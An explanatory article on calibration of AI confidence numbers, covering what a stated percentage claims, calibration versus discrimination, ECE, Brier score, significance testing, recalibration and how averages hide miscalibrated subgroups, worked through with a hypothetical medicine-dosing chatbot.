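# AI confidence numbers: how to test them and what users need to know

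## What does a confidence number on an AI answer claim?

A confidence number is a probability or percentage that an AI system attaches to an answer to indicate how likely that answer is to be right. Programs that sort images or predict illness produced such numbers long before chatbots did. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can produce them too, often by writing one when a user asks. The numbers are appealing because a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so the text alone gives little hint of which answers need checking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. A model whose confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong is much more useful than one whose errors look exactly like its correct answers.

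Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a fever medicine to give a child. The chatbot gives a dose, the interval between doses and a daily maximum, links to a leaflet, and adds "85% confident". That number has no definite meaning yet, because nobody has specified what would make the answer right, or which group of answers should be right 85% of the time.

### Right about what, and among which answers?

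The 85% could be the chance that the whole answer is right, the chance that any one claim in it is right, or the chance that the answer matches the leaflet. Users don't all read it the same way. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight people a mock chatbot with confidence ratings on its replies about a medicine. Some took the rating as the chance that the reply was right, and others as the share of the reply that was right, how well it matched the source, or a sign that the system had already checked it.

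Suppose the 85% applies separately to the dose, the interval and the daily maximum. If errors in the three are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. The errors probably aren't independent, since a chatbot that uses the wrong age band will get both the dose and the maximum wrong. Without knowing how the errors overlap, we can say only that the whole answer has between a 55% and an 85% chance of being right.

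Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, point out that a complex response can be right in general and wrong in its details, so "correct" needs a definition. One solution is to give each claim its own confidence number. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tried this on 100 biographical claims that a language model wrote. The claims that Wikipedia supported had an average confidence of 92%, and the five that it contradicted averaged 83%. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that false claims can still get high numbers when each claim is scored separately.

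Matching the source is a different event again. Many chatbots look up documents and write their answers from them, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separate faithfulness (the retrieved text supports the claim) from factuality (the claim is true). Our chatbot could copy the leaflet's adult dose into its answer about a child, which would be faithful and wrong. It could also give the right dose from its training data when the leaflet doesn't cover children, which would be true and unsupported. The link between the two is the ordinary rule for splitting a probability:

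P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

In a hypothetical example, the 85% is the chance that the claim is faithful. Faithful claims are true 80% of the time, and unfaithful ones 40%. The chance that the claim is true is then 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 74%.

A single dose is either right or wrong, so the percentage has to describe a group of comparable answers. Imagine that a developer collects 1,000 medicine answers that all carry 85%, and that 850 of them are right. The number is correct for the whole group. But if 900 of those answers concern adults, with 810 right, and 100 concern children, with 40 right, then the figure for this parent should be 40%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) explains formally that calibration is a property of a number and a distribution of cases together, so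 a number that fits the whole distribution can be far off for part of it. Every imperfect system has this problem to some degree, because if you look only at the answers it gets wrong, accuracy is zero and any number above zero is too high.

### Calibration and discrimination

Once someone has fixed the event and the group, other people can check the number. Calibration is the match between confidence and results: of the answers marked 80%, about 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration with a formula that amounts to this:

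P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Confidence numbers are perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, the fraction of answers with confidence p that are right is p. This condition applies only to groups of answers, so one wrong dose at 85% confidence doesn't show that the numbers are miscalibrated; about 15 in every 100 answers at that level should be wrong. Perfect calibration can't be achieved in practice, so testers use summaries of the gap between confidence and accuracy, such as the expected calibration error.

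Calibration is separate from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. A system that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence numbers are nearly useless for deciding which answers to check, because right and wrong answers get the same number.

Another system might also be right on 700 of 1,000 answers, but assign 95% confidence to 500 answers and 45% to the other 500. It is calibrated too if 475 of the 95% answers and 225 of the 45% answers are right. A user with time to check 500 answers could then check the 45% answers and catch 275 of the 300 errors. With the always-70% system, the user could only pick answers at random and would catch about 150.

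The two systems differ in discrimination, which is how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the numbers are calibrated. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The always-70% system scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the two-level system scores about 0.8.

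A system can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If it puts 99% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one, the ordering is perfect, but none of the answers given 90% are right. *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk prediction, describes a less extreme case, in which a model overestimates the risk for every patient but still ranks the patients well. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration makes the user misinterpret the score, while zero discrimination means the score carries no information. With enough test results, a developer can correct poor calibration by relabelling the numbers to match the observed rates. Relabelling can't help the always-70% system, because its output doesn't distinguish one answer from another.

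Even when a confidence signal is decent at separating right answers from wrong ones, using it to filter out errors can mean discarding many right answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), filtering with a well-calibrated signal that had a discrimination score of 0.71 could cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, but this required discarding 52% of the right answers.

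Miscalibrated confidence numbers are overconfident if they are on average higher than the share of answers that are right, and underconfident if they are lower. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy. Across the 11 models tested, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, an overconfidence of nine percentage points. An average like this can hide errors in opposite directions. The same models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, and with a different mix of questions those errors could have averaged out to zero while the numbers were still wrong on both kinds of test.

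### Where the numbers come from

The parent can't see how the chatbot arrived at 85%, and there are at least five ways to produce such a number.

The oldest kind of confidence number comes from classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of a fixed set of categories. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) explains that a logistic regression outputs a probability for each category directly, a random forest can use the share of its decision trees that vote for a category, and a neural network typically uses a softmax, a function that turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but they may not match how often the classifier is right. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer network. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above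 its accuracy.

Language models have a similar quantity built in. They produce text in small pieces, called tokens, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the answer's token probability, which is the chance that the model would write exactly that text. Because this probability applies to the exact wording, "5 ml", "five millilitres" and "one teaspoon" split the probability between them even if they all amount to the same dose. Liao and Vaughan note that a model can therefore appear uncertain simply because a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

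Chatbot users usually see verbalized confidence, a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. The model generates this text by the same process as the answer itself. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) observed that language models had no explicit training in expressing calibrated uncertainty, and proposed a method to train them. The stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues held 99 answers fixed and asked two models for their confidence again in equivalent words. The numbers moved by four to eight points on average, and the rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

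Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This assumes that a model's answers vary where its knowledge is weak, but sometimes they don't. In the same experiment, all three repeat answers agreed with the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement was the weakest signal there, with discrimination scores of 0.77 and 0.79, against 0.96 and 0.94 for verbalized confidence. Matta and colleagues got the opposite ranking, with 0.83 for agreement and 0.56 for verbalized confidence. The results probably differ because Matta and colleagues used 16 repeats where Meyer and colleagues used three, and a different model and question set. Neither method is a safe default, since their ranking can change from one study to another.

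Finally, a second model can grade the first. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) distinguishes a verifier, which judges the quality of an answer regardless of which model wrote it, from a calibration model, which estimates how likely a particular model's output is to be correct. The second model also makes mistakes. Behzad and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict when an income-predicting model would be wrong, and the tree was right 66% of the time.

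Any of these numbers can lie between 0 and 100 without being calibrated. Good calibration in one kind also doesn't guarantee it in another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated verbalized confidence, or the reverse.

### The machine's calibration and the user's

The parent's own confidence in the chatbot may differ from 85%. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's internal confidence in its answers separately from people's confidence in them. They showed people the questions and the model's explanations, without any confidence number, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. Longer explanations raised their estimates even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

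So calibrating a chatbot's confidence numbers is a separate task from calibrating the user's trust. If answers marked "85%" are right about 60% of the time, a user who has learned this from experience has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated chatbot. Trust can also be badly calibrated when the number is sound, as when a user ignores a sound 85% because the explanation reads well.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will usually do well, but by this definition that is compliance, not appropriate reliance, because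 the person isn't telling good advice from bad.

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which researchers first described in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated and wrong more often than a real product might be, so these figures don't transfer to clinics, but they suggest that expertise alone doesn't protect people.

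The 85% can help the parent only if somebody has tested it on answers like this one. Public evidence of such tests is scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They say they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere. The parent must also know what event the number refers to, which set of answers it covers, and how to act differently at 85% than at 60%.

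The parent must also be able to tell what the confidence is based on. It might reflect how much of the training data resembled this question, how strongly the details of the case favour this dose over another, or how much the situation differs from anything the system was trained or tested on. If the confidence is only 85% because the question left out the child's weight, the parent can add it and ask again. If it is only 85% because the medicine barely appears in the training data, rewording the question won't help, and the parent should call a pharmacist.

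## How can confidence numbers be tested for calibration?

A calibration test compares the confidence numbers on a set of answers with the share of those answers that are right. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to collect the answers fairly and to tell a real gap between confidence and accuracy from chance.

Suppose the developer of the medicine chatbot tests it on 1,000 questions. To keep the sums simple, assume the chatbot gives only three confidence numbers: 95%, 75% and 55%.

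### Collecting and grading the answers

The test questions should be new to the chatbot. If the developer has already used them to train it, write its instructions or adjust its confidence numbers, it will probably do better on them than on new questions from users. The test questions should also resemble what users ask, in roughly the same mix, because confidence numbers that are accurate for one mix of questions can be wrong for another.

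The developer then runs the chatbot under the same conditions in which people use it, and stores each answer with its confidence number before anyone grades it. Without that record, someone could easily rerun or drop unfavorable cases after seeing the results.

The prompt (the text that a model receives before it answers) can greatly change the result of a calibration test, at least for token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open language models on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations. They held each answer and its grade fixed and computed the answer's average token probability after different prompts. After a bare question, the probability averaged 0.149 and was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models usually looked underconfident. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer,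 it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20, so the same models looked overconfident.

The developer needs to write down the grading rule in advance and use graders who can't see the confidence numbers. A stricter rule makes any system look more overconfident, because it lowers accuracy without changing the stated confidence. When Kim and Kang accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, instead of also accepting answers that contained it or were part of it, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on average. For the medicine chatbot, the developer would have to decide whether a correct dose with the wrong daily maximum counts as right.

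Some answers will come without a usable confidence number. In one of Kim and Kang's combinations, this happened about 10% of the time, often because a long answer hit the length limit before the model stated its confidence. If the developer leaves these answers out, the test no longer covers the same set of answers that users see, so the report should at least count them.

### The reliability diagram and the ECE

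After grading, the developer groups the answers by confidence number and compares each number with the share that was right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 5 points |
| All (average 81%) | 1,000 | 735 | 73.5% | 7.5 points |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that were right on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated numbers lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Here all three points lie below it, and the 95% point is furthest away. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the diagram to tables that weather forecasters were compiling by 1920 and notes that OpenAI still used one in its report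 on GPT-4. A good diagram also shows how many answers each point is based on, because a point based on five answers otherwise looks the same as one based on 500.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, acc_b is the share of that group that is right, and conf_b is its average confidence. For the chatbot, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.075. On average, an answer's confidence number is 7.5 percentage points away from the share of answers with that number that are right.

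This ECE equals the overall overconfidence in the last row of the table because the chatbot is overconfident at all three confidence levels. If it were underconfident at 55%, that gap would still add to the ECE but would partly cancel the others in the overall average.

When a system gives numbers such as 83.2% and 83.7%, few answers share exactly the same number, so testers sort the answers into ranges called bins. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the two usual kinds of bins, those that cover equal stretches of the confidence scale and those that hold equal numbers of answers.

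### Which gaps could be chance?

The 200 answers marked 55% are a sample. With another 200 questions, the chatbot might have got 108 right, or 93. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n answers is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 55% group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 7 points. The long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 57%, which includes 55%, so the 5-point gap may be due to chance. The 95% group's 10-point gap is far outside its 3-point margin. The 75% group is borderline, with a gap of 5 points and a margin of just over 5.

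Even a perfectly calibrated system gets an ECE above zero by chance, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling. If the chatbot's three numbers were exactly right, a test with 1,000 answers would still produce an ECE of about 0.015 on average, and a test with 100 answers would produce about 0.05. An ECE of 0.075 is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration if the test had 1,000 answers, but weak evidence if it had 100. The ECE also varied much more between small samples than between large ones when *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples of 50 to 500 items from a set of 771.

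Consistency sampling is one formal test that makes this comparison precise. The tester assumes that the confidence numbers are right, simulates thousands of sets of results on that assumption, computes the ECE of each, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real one. For the chatbot, simulated ECEs would rarely exceed 0.03, so its actual ECE of 0.075 would clearly fail the test. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) also describes the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which combines the differences between expected and observed counts into a single statistic. In this example the statistic is about 111, and a calibrated system would exceed 7.8 only one time in 20.

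Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, argues that a team deciding whether to release a system needs a pass or a fail, and that a score alone leaves somebody to judge whether it looks good enough. His methods are for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or a robot's position, but three of his points carry over to right and wrong answers:

- Testing many groups produces false alarms. With ten separate tests at the 5% level, a perfectly calibrated system has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of groups. With three groups, the chatbot's 95% group still fails, and the other two pass.
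- A test can look for overconfidence only. If the chatbot's doses are right more often than it claims, the developer may decide that no one is in danger.
- With enough answers, every real system fails a test for perfect calibration, because tiny gaps become detectable. The developer can set a tolerance beforehand, such as 3 points, and test whether the gap is larger than that. The 95% group fails this test too, because its share right is at most about 88% and the tolerance only reaches down to 92%.

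Passing a calibration test is weaker evidence than failing one. If the 55% group really has a 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy, a test with 200 answers in that group will detect it only about 30% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the developer would need nearly 800 answers in the group.

### How many answers does a useful test need?

Medical researchers have long studied this question because they check risk models on new patients before doctors use them. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, resampled a large set of patient data to see how six published models performed at different sample sizes. They recommended at least 100 events (cases where the predicted outcome occurs), and ideally 200 or more. For a chatbot, the scarce outcome is usually a wrong answer. If the chatbot is right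 90% of the time, the developer needs about 1,000 questions to collect 100 errors.

Later work suggests that this is a minimum. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 events and 200 non-events can give imprecise results, especially for calibration, and recommends simulating the planned test to find the right sample size. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* gives an example using a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate. The researchers assumed the model was perfectly calibrated and drew 100 random samples of 100 patients each. The calibration curves still varied from sample to sample by chance.

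Under the margin formula, a tester needs roughly 200 AI answers to measure a group's share of correct answers to within 5 percentage points if that share is near 85%, and roughly 400 if it is near 50%. A test with five confidence groups therefore needs one or two thousand answers, and a separate claim about children's medicines would need a similar number of answers on that topic. Detecting very small errors requires far more. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) reports a simulation in which a test with 50,000 cases detected a small miscalibration only about 60% of the time, though the paper concerns predicted averages, not right-or-wrong answers.

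### How the grouping changes the ECE

With three confidence numbers, the groups choose themselves. With a hundred different numbers, the ECE depends on where the tester draws the lines.

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin from 70% to 80% holds 150 answers marked 72%, of which 82% are right, and 150 marked 78%, of which 68% are right. Both confidence numbers are off by 10 points. But the average confidence in the bin is 75%, and 75% of the answers are right, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

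Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that averaging within bins never makes the calibration error look larger than it is. They also proved that for any choice of bins, a system could have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. The effect is less extreme in real systems. An image classifier they tested seemed to have an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as large.

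Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each one holds few answers and chance gaps inflate the total. In the extreme case, each bin holds one answer, so the share right is either 0% or 100%. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly gets an ECE of at least 0.33, while one who always says 50% gets an ECE close to zero.

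Verbalized confidence is also harder to bin because language models tend to give a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (Dai and Wang, 2026), most of GPT-5.2's confidence numbers on a general-knowledge test were 90, 95 or 100. Changing the number of bins moved large blocks of answers across a boundary at once, and the ECE differed by up to 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. The easiest solution is to give each common number its own bin, as in the chatbot example. Błasiok and Nakkiran consider this reasonable for any system that uses a small, fixed set of probabilities.

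For other systems, researchers have developed several estimators that depend less on the tester's choices.

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of each squared gap that is expected from chance. In the version Kumar and colleagues tested, this part is acc_b × (1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1). The chatbot's 55% group has a squared gap of 0.0025, and chance accounts for about 0.0013 of that, or half. In the 95% group, chance accounts for only 0.0003 out of 0.0100. The correction comes from meteorology, where *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* had shown that uncorrected estimates exaggerate how much recalibration could improve a forecast. Kumar and colleagues also proved that the number of answers needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins for the debiased estimator, but with the number of bins itself for the uncorrected one.

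Other methods choose the number of bins based on the data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) used one called ECE-sweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, going from lowest confidence to highest.

SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, uses a weighted average instead of bins. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the errors of the answers, giving the most weight to those with nearby confidence numbers. A fixed rule sets the width of the neighbourhood, so the tester has nothing to tune. SmoothECE also removes an oddity of the exact, unbinned ECE. If a system marks 200 answers 50% and half are right, the ECE is zero. If it instead marks the right answers 50.1% and the wrong ones 49.9%, a change no user would care about, the ECE jumps to almost 0.5, while SmoothECE stays close to zero.

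The newest proposals start from what a finite test can establish. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, present a theorem that no method can estimate the ECE accurately for every conceivable system, however many answers it uses. Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence and computes each answer's error, which is the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the confidence. It then averages the products of neighbouring errors. If the numbers are calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products cancel out. If the system is overconfident in some range, the errors there tend to be negative together, so their products are positive on average. Apart from sampling noise, rankECE never overstates the average squared gap, and it understates it badly only if calibration changes sharply between neighbouring confidence levels. *Testable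 and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) also argues that a measure is of little use unless it can be estimated from a small sample.

These refinements probably matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Chidambaram (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared the binned ECE of image classifiers with a smoothed version, and the two tracked each other closely. Kim and Kang used four estimators to compare the ECE of verbalized confidence with that of token probabilities. Switching estimators changed the difference by at most 0.027 on average, while switching prompts changed it by 0.287. A developer with limited time should get the prompt and the grading right first, then pick an estimator and report which one they used.

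### Why the ECE is not enough

A chatbot that puts 73.5% on every answer, like the always-70% system in the previous section, would have an ECE of zero on this test. Bröcker (2008) observes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. Hartline and colleagues proved that replacing a set of varied confidence numbers with their average never worsens the score on ECE or the other calibration measures they examined, and often improves it. A developer who picks the system with the lowest ECE could therefore choose one that gives every answer the same number.

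The Brier score doesn't have this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, a right answer scores (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025, and a wrong one scores 0.95², or about 0.90. The chatbot's Brier score over all 1,000 answers is 0.183.

That figure is hard to interpret by itself. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to split it into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simple derivation:

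Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

0.183 = 0.195 − 0.018 + 0.006

Uncertainty is the share of all answers that are right multiplied by the share that are wrong, or 0.735 × 0.265. The confidence numbers don't affect it. It equals the Brier score of the chatbot that always gives 73.5% as its confidence.

Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy of 73.5%. The tester squares each group's difference and averages the squares, weighted by group size. The groups here are right 85%, 70% and 50% of the time, which gives a resolution of 0.018. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it.

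Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and results, again weighted by group size. It comes to 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05², or about 0.006. Despite the name, a higher value means worse calibration. Reliability uses the same gaps as the ECE but squares them, so large gaps count for more.

Siegert's derivation implies that if the developer replaced the stated 95%, 75% and 55% with the observed 85%, 70% and 50%, the Brier score on these answers would fall by exactly the reliability term, to 0.177. That is only 9% below the 0.195 of the chatbot that always says 73.5%. Most of the score comes from wrong answers that the chatbot can't distinguish from right ones, and correcting the numbers won't change that.

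The Brier score also ranks the two chatbots sensibly. The miscalibrated chatbot gets a better (lower) score, 0.183 against 0.195 for the one that always says 73.5%, because its numbers are more informative. But the uncertainty part of the score depends on accuracy, so Brier scores from tests of different difficulty aren't comparable. A high score also doesn't prove bad calibration, since a perfectly calibrated system can have one.

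### Why the Brier score rewards honest numbers

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the system reports c. Its expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − c)² + 0.3 × c² = 0.21 + (c − 0.7)²

This is smallest when c is 0.7. Reporting 90% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25, and so does reporting 50%.

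Some plausible scores reward exaggeration. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the penalty is the plain difference between confidence and result, without squaring. The expected penalty at confidence c is then 0.7 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × c, which is 0.42 if the system reports 70% but only 0.30 if it reports 100%. The logarithmic score is another proper rule, with a harsher penalty for confident errors. Its penalty for a wrong answer is over six times as large at 99% confidence as at 50%, compared with about four times under the Brier score.

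This property matters most when developers use a score as a training target. Li and colleagues adapted the Brier score to train language models to write better confidence numbers. For one Llama model, the average ECE over five sets of questions fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Hartline and colleagues have tried to design a score that measures only calibration and also rewards honest reporting. Their measure splits the answers into two groups at a confidence level, squares the total error in each group, and averages the result over all possible splits. It approaches zero for calibrated numbers as the sample grows, and no forecaster can expect to do better by reporting anything other than the true probabilities.

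The discrimination score from the previous section measures how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, which neither the ECE nor the Brier score measures directly. Its technical name is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The chatbot scores 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5. Its score is not higher mainly because 75 of the 265 wrong answers in the table have the top confidence number, 95%. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models*, evaluated 80 models and found that well-calibrated models were not necessarily good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

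### Correcting the numbers

Relabelling the numbers to remove a consistent pattern of error is called recalibration, and it doesn't require retraining the model.

It helps to know the shape of the error first. Medical statisticians often describe it with two quantities. In an abstract for a 2020 symposium, Archer, Snell and colleagues define calibration-in-the-large as agreement between predictions and outcomes on average, and the calibration slope as agreement across the range of predictions. For right and wrong answers, the tester can fit this equation:

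log-odds of being right = a + b × log-odds of the confidence number

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Perfect calibration means an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the numbers are too extreme, or too far from 50%. The chatbot has an intercept of 0.02 and a slope of 0.60, so its numbers are too extreme, with almost no other shift to correct. Many different patterns could produce an ECE of 0.075, and the slope and intercept narrow them down.

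Temperature scaling is a simple correction for numbers that are too extreme. It divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the classifier turns them into probabilities. For a single confidence number, this amounts to dividing the log-odds by T. A temperature above 1 moves the number towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it away from 50%. The developer chooses the T that gives the best logarithmic score on a set of graded answers.

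For the chatbot, the best T is about 1.64. It changes 95% to 86%, 75% to 66% and 55% to 53%. On these 1,000 answers, the ECE drops from 0.075 to about 0.02. It doesn't reach zero because one temperature can't close all three gaps exactly, and the middle group is now underconfident. The AUROC stays at 0.68 because ranking the answers by confidence still gives the same order.

Another method, histogram binning, replaces each confidence number with the share of those answers that were right, here 85%, 70% and 50%. The ECE on the same 1,000 answers is now exactly zero, but the method gives zero for any system on the data it was fitted to, so this is not evidence that the new numbers are calibrated. The new 50% still has a margin of error of 7 points. Temperature scaling adjusts only one parameter, so it is less likely to fit noise, but its result on the fitting data also makes calibration look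 better than it is.

Recalibration therefore needs its own data, separate from the training data and the final test. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues split 50,000 images into 20,000 for recalibrating, 5,000 for choosing the bins and 25,000 for measuring the remaining error. A developer with 2,000 graded medicine answers might use 500 to fit the temperature and keep 1,500 for the test. Histogram binning would need more than 500 because it estimates a separate rate for each group. Kumar and colleagues combined the two methods by fitting a smooth curve and then averaging it within bins. With 1,000 images for recalibration and 100 bins per category, this left 35% less calibration error than histogram binning.

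Recalibration data should also be collected with the same prompt that will be used for users' questions. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another. Comparisons of correction methods should measure more than calibration, because the method that turns every number into 73.5% would win on calibration alone. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting calibration together with sharpness, which reflects how informative the numbers still are.

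### What a developer should publish

The most useful thing a developer can publish is a table showing how many answers got each confidence number and how many of those were right. Six counts were enough to calculate every result about the chatbot in this section, including the ECE, the Brier score and its parts, the AUROC, the margins of error and the best temperature. Readers can use the counts to check the developer's figures or try a different grouping, which they can't do with the ECE alone.

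The counts need some context. Kim and Kang end their study with a checklist for researchers who compare kinds of confidence, and much of it applies to developers too. Together with the other findings above, it suggests that a developer should also publish:

- where the test questions came from, and whether the developer had used any of them in training, tuning or recalibration
- the model version, the full prompt, and how the system produced its confidence numbers
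- the rule for grading answers, who or what applied it, and how many answers had no usable number
- the accuracy, the ECE with its bins or estimator, the Brier score and the AUROC, each with a margin of error
- the recalibration method, if there was one, and the size of the separate data set behind it
- the same table for any group of users or questions that the developer makes claims about.

Bootstrapping is an easy way to calculate margins of error for the summary scores. It draws new samples of the same size from the test answers, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score each time. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does this, and also computes the ECE with several numbers of bins and with smoothed estimators so that readers can see whether the choice of method affects the result.

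A published table describes one version of a system, tested with one prompt on one set of questions. If the developer changes the model or its instructions, the confidence numbers need to be tested again, even if accuracy stays the same.

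## When do numbers that pass the test still mislead?

The earlier example of doses for adults and children showed that a number can be right on average and far off for one group. Some users meet that error every day. Take 1,200 answers from the medicine chatbot that all carry 90%:

| Topic | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common medicines | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |
| Rare medicines | 200 | 120 | 60% |
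| All | 1,200 | 1,080 | 90% |

The confidence number has an ECE of zero, and testing a million more answers with the same mix of questions wouldn't change that. But a parent whose child has a rare disease asks only about rare medicines. This parent should expect four in ten answers marked 90% to be wrong, instead of one in ten, and asking more questions won't even out the errors. Everyone else gets a number that is slightly too low, so most users have no reason to complain.

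The gap is 6 points for common medicines and 30 points for rare ones when each group is tested separately. The average, weighted by group size, is 10 points. The two errors cancel in the combined test.

### Which groups do the averages hide?

This happens with real models. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, describe a language model whose calibration error was only 0.02 on questions from five subjects combined, but three and a half times as large on virology, the worst of the five. They also tested LLaMA-65B, a model from 2023, on 57 subjects, and its ECE was lower on all the subjects combined than on most of them separately. Part of that difference is due to chance, because small samples inflate the ECE, but the pattern also appeared in a second data set with larger samples.

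Rare topics are an obvious group to check. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often the items that language models recommended were in the catalogue. On Amazon data, this rate fell from 52.1% for users whose target item was popular to 28.2% for users whose target was obscure with a Mistral model, and from 50.0% to 40.0% with a Claude model. Both models' average stated confidence hardly changed. Filtering out low-confidence recommendations reduced made-up items by a median of only 0.02 percentage points across 48 combinations of settings.

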